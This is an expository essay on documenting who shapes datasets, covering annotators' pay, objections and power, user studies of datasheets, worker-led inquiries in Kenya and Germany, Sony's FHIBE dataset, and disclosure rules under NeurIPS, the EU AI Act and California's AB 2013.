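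Timing also matters. Hall and colleagues report that the organisers of World Wide Dishes kept a shared document throughout the project, and that nine of them wrote structured reflections at least four months after data collection ended. Notes made during a project preserve details that people later forget or remember more kindly, while later reflections can include problems that nobody had noticed at the time. A team could do both by keeping the change history as it works and returning to the dissent field after release.

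Nobody should have to take part. In the project on gender-related violence, 28 of the 44 people who attended the second round of workshops went on to annotate more articles, and Gao and colleagues concluded that more involvement isn't always better. They also set the rates of pay without asking the participants, because they didn't want to burden people with a consultation when budgets and payment systems left little to decide. That may have been reasonable, but the record should include such decisions and name the people who made them.

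For the hate-speech project, paying annotators to contribute would be fairly cheap. The labels cost 7,200 dollars (20,000 posts × 3 labels × 12 cents). Paying all 12 annotators 10 dollars an hour for two hours of writing would add 240 dollars, or about 3 per cent. Translation and paying someone to collect the comments would cost extra.

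## What changes once these relations are written down?

A record of who decided what would have some value even if only historians ever opened it. But most people who favour reflexive documentation hope it will change how others make or use data, and that requires several steps. In the invented hate-speech project, four annotators objected that the new rule missed insults about accents and religion. Their objection could make a difference like this:

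1. The university group records the objection.
2. A developer who is choosing data for a content filter reads it.
3. The developer has leverage, which here means a budget for relabelling or the freedom to use other data.
4. The developer has the posts about migrants relabelled.

If each of the last three steps happened half the time, one recorded objection in eight would lead to a change. The real rates are unknown. A small study of ordinary datasheets provides experimental evidence on the second step. The evidence on leverage and changed decisions comes from individual cases, in which several things usually happened at once.

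### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

Karen Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran the experiment with 23 people who work with machine-learning data, eight of them students. (This is a different Boyd from the one who wrote *QUINTA*.) Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

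All participants received 171 sample photographs, in which Boyd had deliberately included far too many light-skinned men. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. In it, Boyd acknowledged that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented.

| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
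|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After a direct question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference is in the direction Gebru and colleagues would hope for, but the groups are small. If the datasheet had made no difference to which 11 people spoke up unprompted, seven or more of them would still have been in the datasheet group about 15 per cent of the time by chance. A trial would need around 40 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference this large.

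The datasheet also included warnings about two of the problems Boyd was waiting for readers to notice, so the experiment partly tested whether people repeat a warning they have just read. But some participants did more than repeat the warnings. One began to worry about bias while reading how the photographs had been sampled. Another joked that much of the datasheet was irrelevant, then read that nobody had analysed the effect on the people pictured and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

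By the end of the interviews, 22 of the 23 participants had named at least one ethical issue. The exception was the only person who had received a datasheet but not read it. Asking engineers whether they see a problem may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with much less effort. The issues may also have been unusually easy to notice, since the interviews took place in July 2020, during the protests after the killing of George Floyd.

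All four participants who considered replacing the photographs altogether had a datasheet. But this was an exercise, with no client waiting for the system. In a real job, they would also have needed a manager willing to listen. Another participant told Boyd, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

Boyd's experiment used Gebru and colleagues' questions, so it can't show whether describing who held power would have had any effect. Other user studies don't settle this either. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* is based on interviews with 14 practitioners at one technology company, who answered questions taken from datasheets. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) tested reflexive prompts, but on annotators and without a comparison group.

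There doesn't seem to be a trial of reflexive documentation itself, although one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give half the developers the ordinary entry on insults to migrants and the other half the reflexive one, then give half of each group a budget for relabelling. If only developers with both the reflexive entry and a budget asked for new labels, that would be good evidence that a record leads to changes only when its reader has the power to make them.

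### Research by data workers

Data workers have also begun to write their own records, mostly for colleagues, journalists and lawmakers. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls travelling for years to collect workers' stories, including those of Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. The Data Workers' Inquiry was an attempt to hand the research over to such workers.

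*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which 25 data workers from ten countries chose their own questions and investigated their own workplaces. Between 2023 and 2025, they published 21 works, including comics, podcasts, documentaries and written reports. Each inquiry takes two to four months, and the project pays the workers for every hour. They own what they produce and decide whether to sign it. They can also consult lawyers, union representatives and trauma therapists.

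Some of the works cover terms that a requester would probably leave out. Data Workers' Inquiry lists a report by Alexis Chávez on workers whom Amazon Mechanical Turk pays in gift cards instead of money. A record of only their hourly rate would be accurate, but it would not show that they could spend their earnings at only one company. Another report, by Mophat Okinyi, covers the thousands of accounts that the platform Remotasks shut down in African countries in March 2024.

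All the participants already had some involvement in organising workers. This was a sensible precaution, because they knew the risks and had people to turn to, but their experiences may not be typical. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe the method rather than its results, so their paper isn't evidence that the inquiries improved anyone's pay or contract.

### Longer contracts in Nairobi

Kenya's Data Labelers Association has a stronger claim to have changed something. It began in late 2023 as a collective of ten data workers, according to Arets's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. They wanted to start a trade union but found that difficult in Kenya, so they launched an association in February 2025 instead. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported that it had 339 members after a week. By June 2026 it had 1,100.

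*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists the association's demands, which include better pay, better mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. These agreements also limit documentation, because workers can't add to a record what they have promised not to discuss.

In 2025 the association's co-founder Ephantus Kanyugi told Arets that the labelling firm CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reported that CloudFactory was offering three- and six-month contracts on new projects, and presented this as a sign that the association's publicity was working. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it. WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, carried out a survey with the association and gives no explanation from CloudFactory. The firm might have offered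 longer contracts because a client ordered more work or because experienced people kept leaving. A dated letter from the association and a reply from the firm would make the link much more convincing.

The joint survey could help detect later changes in pay. Its 57 respondents earned an average of about 200 dollars in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Most made at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and work costs by WageIndicator's standard. The survey is a weak baseline because the respondents were volunteers and many workers in Kenya were losing their jobs at the time.

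Content moderators in Essen, Germany, won breaks from their screens and special glasses to reduce eye strain. In *Organizing Across Borders*, Kinyua, who later became president of the Data Labelers Association, recounts meeting them at a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024. The moderators also took part in the Data Workers' Inquiry, but Kinyua attributes these improvements to negotiation. A written account of eye strain may have helped them make their case, but their employer also had a legal reason to listen, because German law gives works councils like theirs a say in health protection at work.

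Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, tries to put some pressure on platforms where workers have no such rights. It scores platforms out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and publishes the results. A company can see which missing policy lost it a point, adopt the policy and ask for a better score. If a platform introduces an appeals process for banned workers soon after losing a point for not having one, Fairwork's claim to have caused the change is fairly credible. But this is still Fairwork's own account of its influence, and workers would need to confirm that appeals ever succeed.

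### What happened after workers spoke to the press

A disclosure can also lead to changes that workers didn't want. In February 2026, people who labelled recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses told journalists that they had seen private and sometimes sexual footage. They worked in Nairobi for Sama, the outsourcing company that had also employed some members of the African Content Moderators Union. HapaKenya (2026) reports that on 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation that the office had opened into the glasses on its own initiative.

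Less than two months after the workers' accounts appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. The company said this affected 1,108 workers, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was closing down.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), describes the job losses as potential retaliation. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't establish Meta's motive. Meta might have wanted to punish the workers, distance itself from a supplier in legal trouble, or stop sending private footage to that supplier.

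Whatever the motive, all four steps took place. The workers described what they had seen, people with power paid attention, and decisions changed. The workers had enough influence to start an investigation, but they could not keep their jobs, because the commissioner's role was to protect people's privacy and Meta could end the contract without consulting the workers.

A requester that dislikes a record can replace the supplier instead of changing its own instructions, which is a serious problem for reflexive documentation. Annotators who contribute to a record therefore need some protection in the contract, such as several months' notice or severance pay if the requester leaves, although even that would only delay the loss of their jobs.

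### Paying people for their own faces

A requester with enough money can also change these relations first and then document what it did. Sony AI did this with FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing whether computer-vision models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 adults, taken in 81 countries and areas.

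In the Sofia order, a contractor had to decide whether a woman with a Lebanese father and a Brazilian mother was Middle Eastern or Latin American. For FHIBE, she would choose one or more of 20 ancestry subregions herself. Checkers could record their own view of visible features such as eye colour, but they couldn't overwrite her answer and did not check ancestry.

The record is also unusually specific about pay, consent and withdrawal:

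- Sony told the vendors that collected the images to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. Median pay for the people pictured was 12 times the minimum wage.
- The people pictured signed consent forms that covered the publication of their images. To avoid pressure on them, Sony told vendors not to reward anyone for recruiting others.
- The people pictured can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony promises to remove their images and, if possible, substitute similar ones. Annotators can withdraw the personal details they gave.

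These terms are much better than those for the family photographs on Workerhub, but they have limits. The pay figures depend on what vendors reported and on how long Sony expected the work to take. If a task took three times as long as estimated, a payment calculated as 12 times the minimum wage would be only four times the minimum wage. Someone on a very low income may also find such a payment hard to refuse, and more than 70 per cent of the images come from lower-middle-income economies.

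Withdrawal has practical limits too. One of Boyd's engineers pointed out that people who had already downloaded an embarrassing photograph would still have it, and many developers kept using an older version of ImageNet after its removals. Sony can correct the official copy of FHIBE, but it can't be sure of reaching every other copy.

Sony also kept control of most decisions. It chose the purpose and the categories, although people could add answers in their own words. Participants had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the forms, which excluded people who would have understood them only in another language. In a power map, the people pictured would move from "absent" to "decides" in the rows for their own labels and the use of their own photographs, but not in the row for the dataset's purpose.

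Xiang and colleagues report that Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal services and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each image it released, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Sony rejected 5,855 images because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 because the person submitting them might not have been the person pictured.

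Good pay may have contributed to that last problem. Vendors offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. After these removals, Sony's checkers searched online for a random sample of 400 people and still found photographs of 14 of them. Xiang and colleagues could not tell why anyone cheated, but they rightly warn other teams about the incentive.

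FHIBE shows that a company can pay people, let them describe themselves and allow them to withdraw, at least for a test set of this size. It doesn't show that documentation made the company do so. Earlier criticism may have played a part, though. Morgan Scheuerman, one of the paper's authors, had previously criticised computer-vision datasets for putting efficiency over care, and Xiang and colleagues write that they followed recommendations from earlier research. So published criticism of the field reached people with the money and authority to act on it, without having to appear in any particular dataset's record.

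### When everyone can see and nothing changes

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the general case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argued that transparency can be disconnected from power, so a harmful practice may continue after it is exposed, and the public may just become more cynical. They also warned that disclosure can harm vulnerable people, and that an organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important parts.

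Kinyua came to a similar conclusion after the launch of the Data Labelers Association, writing that "visibility doesn't automatically translate to structural change". The association still needed money, allies and full-time organisers. Similarly, clients of the labelling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia still controlled what workers could read after documentation improved.

Kanyugi told Arets that most association members keep their membership secret because they fear repercussions from the platforms. Leaving names out of a dissent field isn't much protection, because a manager might be able to guess who wrote four objections from a team of 12. Having someone outside the firm combine the objections of several teams would be safer, but the record would lose details that a developer might need.

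A good record can also make a bad arrangement look respectable. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) observes that datasheets have acquired some of the authority of science, and finds that people in the AI industry who raise ethical concerns from their own experience can struggle to be taken seriously. The face client could publish a careful datasheet, win praise for its openness, and still ignore the Sofia founder's doubts about the categories. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues cite a similar criticism of "participation washing", in which companies advertise that they consulted people but give them no influence.

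Asking workers to collect the evidence can create further problems. An annotator who logs unpaid time, for example, is probably not paid for the logging either. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Health Care Work* (2025) notes concerns that gathering data adds to the work and risks of already overburdened workers, and that statistics can obscure what they want to say.

*Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024) cites researchers who argue that workers without bargaining rights have few ways other than data to prove what is happening to them. It also cites projects in which drivers examined their own ride-hailing data for signs of manipulation by the platform. These records don't give drivers power over the platform, but they could support a complaint to a regulator. Without evidence, such a complaint can fail even when the regulator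 is sympathetic.

A second reply is that a team can back the record with some leverage. In the hate-speech project, the foundation can already block the release, so it could withhold approval until the university group has answered every objection in writing and paid the annotators for the time they spent raising them. The group could still reject all four objections to the rule about migrants, but it would have to give its reasons before the dataset came out.

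## What keeps teams from writing such records, and do rules require them?

The foundation behind the hate-speech dataset can insist on written answers to the annotators' objections only if someone has written the objections down. In their 2021 study of the Sofia and Buenos Aires firms, Miceli and colleagues asked why so little of this information is recorded. They report thirty interviews in the published paper but thirty-four in an online abstract. Of the thirty, sixteen were long interviews with workers and managers at the two firms. The other fourteen included interviews with managers at large labelling firms in Kenya, India and Iraq, and with six computer-vision practitioners in Germany, Spain and the United States.

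### Secrecy, blame and lack of time

Clients have a lot of control over what a labelling firm writes down, because they pay for the work and often treat its details as confidential. Anna, an intern auditing the Sofia firm, said it might document its processes more openly "if the customer demands it", but she had never heard of a customer doing so. The firm's founder wanted to carry know-how from one project to the next without revealing one client's methods to another. Some firms handle this problem by keeping their documentation private or not writing any.

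People who do keep records want different things from them. Soo, a project manager in Kenya, had a folder of lessons learned and could look up how a team had solved a problem five years earlier. The Sofia founder wanted written terms she could hold clients to. In Buenos Aires, someone outside the team checked its work and recorded who had made each mistake, including those the team corrected before the client noticed. These purposes can conflict. Lessons are useful only if people admit what went wrong, and an annotator who expects the record to be used against her has good reason not to write that an instruction confused her.

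When the researchers asked why reports didn't cover more, the most common answer was lack of time. Andre, an engineer at an American start-up that makes scanners to detect contamination on hands, said many other tasks took priority over documentation. Emmanuel, who worked on waste-sorting equipment in Barcelona, had no time between projects to write anything. He thought companies would stop postponing documentation if it were part of the deadline.

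Short projects are the hardest case. Nati, from the Buenos Aires firm, gave the example of a client who buys eighty hours of work, which the firm then spends twenty hours documenting. Suppose the firm charges 10 dollars an hour and each hour costs it 8 dollars. The order would earn a profit of 160 dollars, but twenty unpaid hours of documentation would cost the same amount, leaving the firm with nothing. On an order for 800 hours, the same twenty hours would take a tenth of the profit.

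Some documents exist but are hard to use. In Buenos Aires, a project's objectives appeared in three documents, and several documents needed updating whenever the team changed. It wasn't clear what a project guide should contain, so colleagues wrote what they remembered. When they couldn't find something later, they didn't know whether anyone had documented it. The Sofia founder complained that workers asked questions the training documents already answered, but she also said many of the workers didn't speak good English.

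The researchers made most of their observations while studying work practices in general, and "lack of time" is an easy answer to give an interviewer. A client could test that explanation by paying for the twenty hours. If the team still didn't record who chose the categories, time probably wasn't the main obstacle.

### What might persuade a company

Miceli and colleagues suggest four incentives for companies to document reflexively: preserving knowledge, holding one another to account, preparing for audits and complying with regulation.

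Any firm that loses experienced workers has a reason to record what they know. That reason is strong for instructions on how to outline a half-hidden cyclist, but weaker for annotators' objections to a category, because their replacements can do the job without knowing about those objections.

Labelling firms already keep some documentation, including instructions, to prove that they did what the client asked. But this mainly protects the companies that signed the contract, and it would do nothing about the face-data client's five ethnicity categories.

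Good records help a company find out why a product failed in public, and they might help an internal ethics team find the problem before release. But records can also show that the company knew about the problem. Suppose the face client's system kept locking out people of mixed ancestry. A note of the founder's doubts would help engineers fix the system, but a cautious legal department might prefer not to have the note because it would also help the customers' lawyers.

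Regulation is the only one of these incentives that doesn't depend on a company seeing an advantage in documentation, and some of the interviewees thought it would work well. In their 2020 study, Miceli and colleagues suggested independent certificates and quality seals for datasets where the law provides no incentive. But a seal helps only if buyers look for it, and Anna's answer suggests that the Sofia firm's clients wouldn't have looked for one.

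### How complete are the records?

The best recent evidence comes from *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, all from venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Those papers describe 2,667 annotation tasks. In each task, people labeled the same data using one set of instructions.

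| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment of annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training of annotators | 18.7% |

Papers also often left out annotators' pay and demographics, and how the team settled disagreements. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech were not consistently better, although an annotator's background is especially relevant there. Teams reported more when they were building a dataset than when they asked people to judge a model's output.

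The researchers found the papers by searching for terms such as "manual annotation". This favours papers that emphasise manual annotation, so reporting across the field may be worse than in their sample. A team may also have completed a step that its paper doesn't mention.

Download pages leave out more. Rondina and colleagues checked the pages for 100 popular datasets, and only eight had the information they were looking for on who collected the data and what those people earned. Thirty-eight of the datasets were about people, but only two of their pages mentioned consent. None of the 100 pages analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. These figures date from 2023 or earlier, and Hugging Face has grown a lot since.

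A newer audit of Hugging Face, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), covers models instead of datasets. It found that dataset declarations were among the major gaps in AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Someone who uses a model may therefore never find the record of its training data, however good, because nothing on the model's page leads to it.

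### Drafting records with a language model

Language models could make documentation much cheaper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details from their 1,603 papers, and tested it on 41 other papers that people had also read. The model matched individual people's first answers 74.8 per cent of the time, while pairs of people matched each other's first answers 79.2 per cent of the time. It matched the answers those people had agreed on 79.9 per cent of the time. Extraction from the 1,603 papers cost 8,300 euros, or about 5 euros a paper. Human reading cost about 150 euros a paper, partly because at least two people read each one.

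A model could draft a dataset's record from emails, contracts and old versions of the instructions in much the same way. It might find the date the face client fixed its five categories, list every later change to the rules and translate the draft into Arabic. The team might then spend two or three hours checking the record instead of twenty hours writing it.

But the model can extract only what somebody wrote. If nobody asked the contractors in Sofia what they thought of the categories, there is no message for it to find. It might fill the gap with something plausible, such as a claim that the annotators received training and raised no concerns. A drafting tool should therefore cite a dated message for each statement and leave the field blank when it can't find one. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for automated checks of dataset papers, where each answer comes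 with its location in the paper.

A model could also interview annotators in their own languages. The interviews would add information that the emails lack, but probably not if the transcripts went to the manager who records mistakes.

Automated checks can also miss the power differences that reflexive documentation is meant to record. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* uses a model to classify annotators as experts or non-experts, and counts anyone with specialist knowledge or from the task's target demographic as an expert. A professor of linguistics and a refugee on piece rates could get the same label, although the professor can far more easily refuse the work. Many of the indicators in *TEDI* (2025) concern whether a document mentions something, such as guidelines for annotators or an independent ethics review. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of 16 resources for evaluating models,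 also considers whether readers can inspect the documentation's stated assumptions. That is a better test, because mentions are easy to produce. If one model writes the record and another only checks that every topic appears, a team could get a perfect score without speaking to an annotator.

### Conference rules

Several sets of rules now require some documentation of data, but they require much more information about the data than about the people who produced it.

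| Rule | Collection | Labelling | People who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Collection process | Instructions and quality control | Crowdworkers' pay |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Process and origin of data | Labelling, as part of data preparation | No specific item |
| EU training-data summary | Main datasets, web domains, user data | No heading of its own | No specific item |
| California, AB 2013 | Sources or owners, dates, licences | Types of labels | No specific item |

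None of these rules specifically asks who chose the label scheme or whether anyone could contest it.

By 2020, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML were asking authors who used a new dataset to describe how they had collected it, including the instructions they gave annotators. In the checklist it introduced in 2021, NeurIPS also asked about crowdworkers' hourly pay. The Croissant file that NeurIPS now requires has no field for pay, so even if a paper reports it, the file that accompanies the data does not.

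It is unclear how much checklists change reporting. ACL introduced one in 2022, based on the NeurIPS version. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. Authors may already have been responding to the NeurIPS checklist, so these results don't rule out an effect from ACL's, but they show no sign of a large one. Neither checklist applies to a company that buys photographs for its own product and never publishes a paper.

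### The European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the choices behind a dataset. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to manage matters such as design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, and their assumptions about what the data measure. If a client using "Latin American" as a category for faces had to comply, it would need to explain what it thinks the category measures. The Act's list of technical documentation also mentions datasheets and labelling procedures. But this documentation is for regulators, and the Act doesn't require developers to include annotators' pay or objections.

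These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, puts that delay at 16 months. AI in regulated products such as medical devices gets a further 12 months, until August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could increase demand for ethnic labels like those in the Sofia order.

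Even after these dates, many datasets will fall outside Article 10. The Act's list of high-risk systems excludes those that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as some of the face client's products may do. It also doesn't include software that filters hateful posts.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, so the summary should include preference data. Developers name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content, usually the top 10 per cent. They describe user data and synthetic data more briefly. A general description is enough for a private dataset that came from a third party and isn't publicly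 known, so a developer could cover thousands of judgements bought from a labelling firm in one vague line.

The Commission also says the summary should help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer used, consumers, researchers and companies that build on the model, but it does not mention data workers.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. That count was made before companies could be fined, so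 it doesn't show how well they have complied since.

### California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to publish a summary of their training data. The law, now *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels. A company could satisfy that item by writing "helpfulness ratings" without saying who gave them, under what instructions or for what pay. The list is open-ended, so developers may add such details.

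A summary can still give readers a starting point. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists information from "human trainers" among its sources. A reader who learns from this that people contributed could ask OpenAI who employed them.

The law has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair-competition law. The developer xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect, and that the law violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular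 AI found no decision as of 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

### Rules for platform work

Labour law could require platforms to disclose terms that dataset rules leave out, but it is developing separately. In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, agreed to work towards a binding convention on platform work and planned the final negotiations for June 2026. Such conventions bind only the countries that ratify them.

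The EU has a directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. It requires platforms to tell workers about automated monitoring and to have a person review decisions such as closing an account. These rules would address complaints like those of the Venezuelan workers whom platforms banned, but they apply only to work done in the EU. Platforms must give the information to workers and their representatives, but they don't have to include it in a dataset's record.

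### Making a rule harder to satisfy with paperwork

The EU's training-data summary shows why Miceli and colleagues feared that mandatory documentation could become an exercise in compliance. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the developer can fill it in correctly without asking annotators anything.

A rule could ask teams for evidence of the process, such as how many paid hours annotators spent commenting, what objections they raised and which instructions changed as a result. Those answers are harder to invent than a yes to "Did you consult the annotators?" A company could still pay for one hour of comments and make a trivial change, so someone independent should contact a few annotators in a sample of projects.

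The penalty also has to be large enough. In the hate-speech project, consulting the 12 annotators would cost 240 dollars. If inspectors check one project in twenty and always catch a skipped consultation, the fine has to exceed 4,800 dollars (240 ÷ 0.05) to make skipping more expensive than consulting, on average.

It also matters which company has the duty. Miceli and colleagues want regulators to consider how the companies in a supply chain relate to one another. If the law required only the labelling firm to write the record, that firm would have to pay for the twenty hours and would still be bound by the requester's confidentiality agreement. It would make more sense to make the requester responsible and have it pay for the labelling firm's time. The law could also override any contract term that stops a supplier from disclosing pay or objections. This should be easier to defend than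 a duty to name sources, because competitors can't use an hourly wage to work out which data to collect.

Small orders need a shorter form. For an eighty-hour job, the record might contain only the dated instructions, the pay and any objections, and would probably take an hour or two to write.
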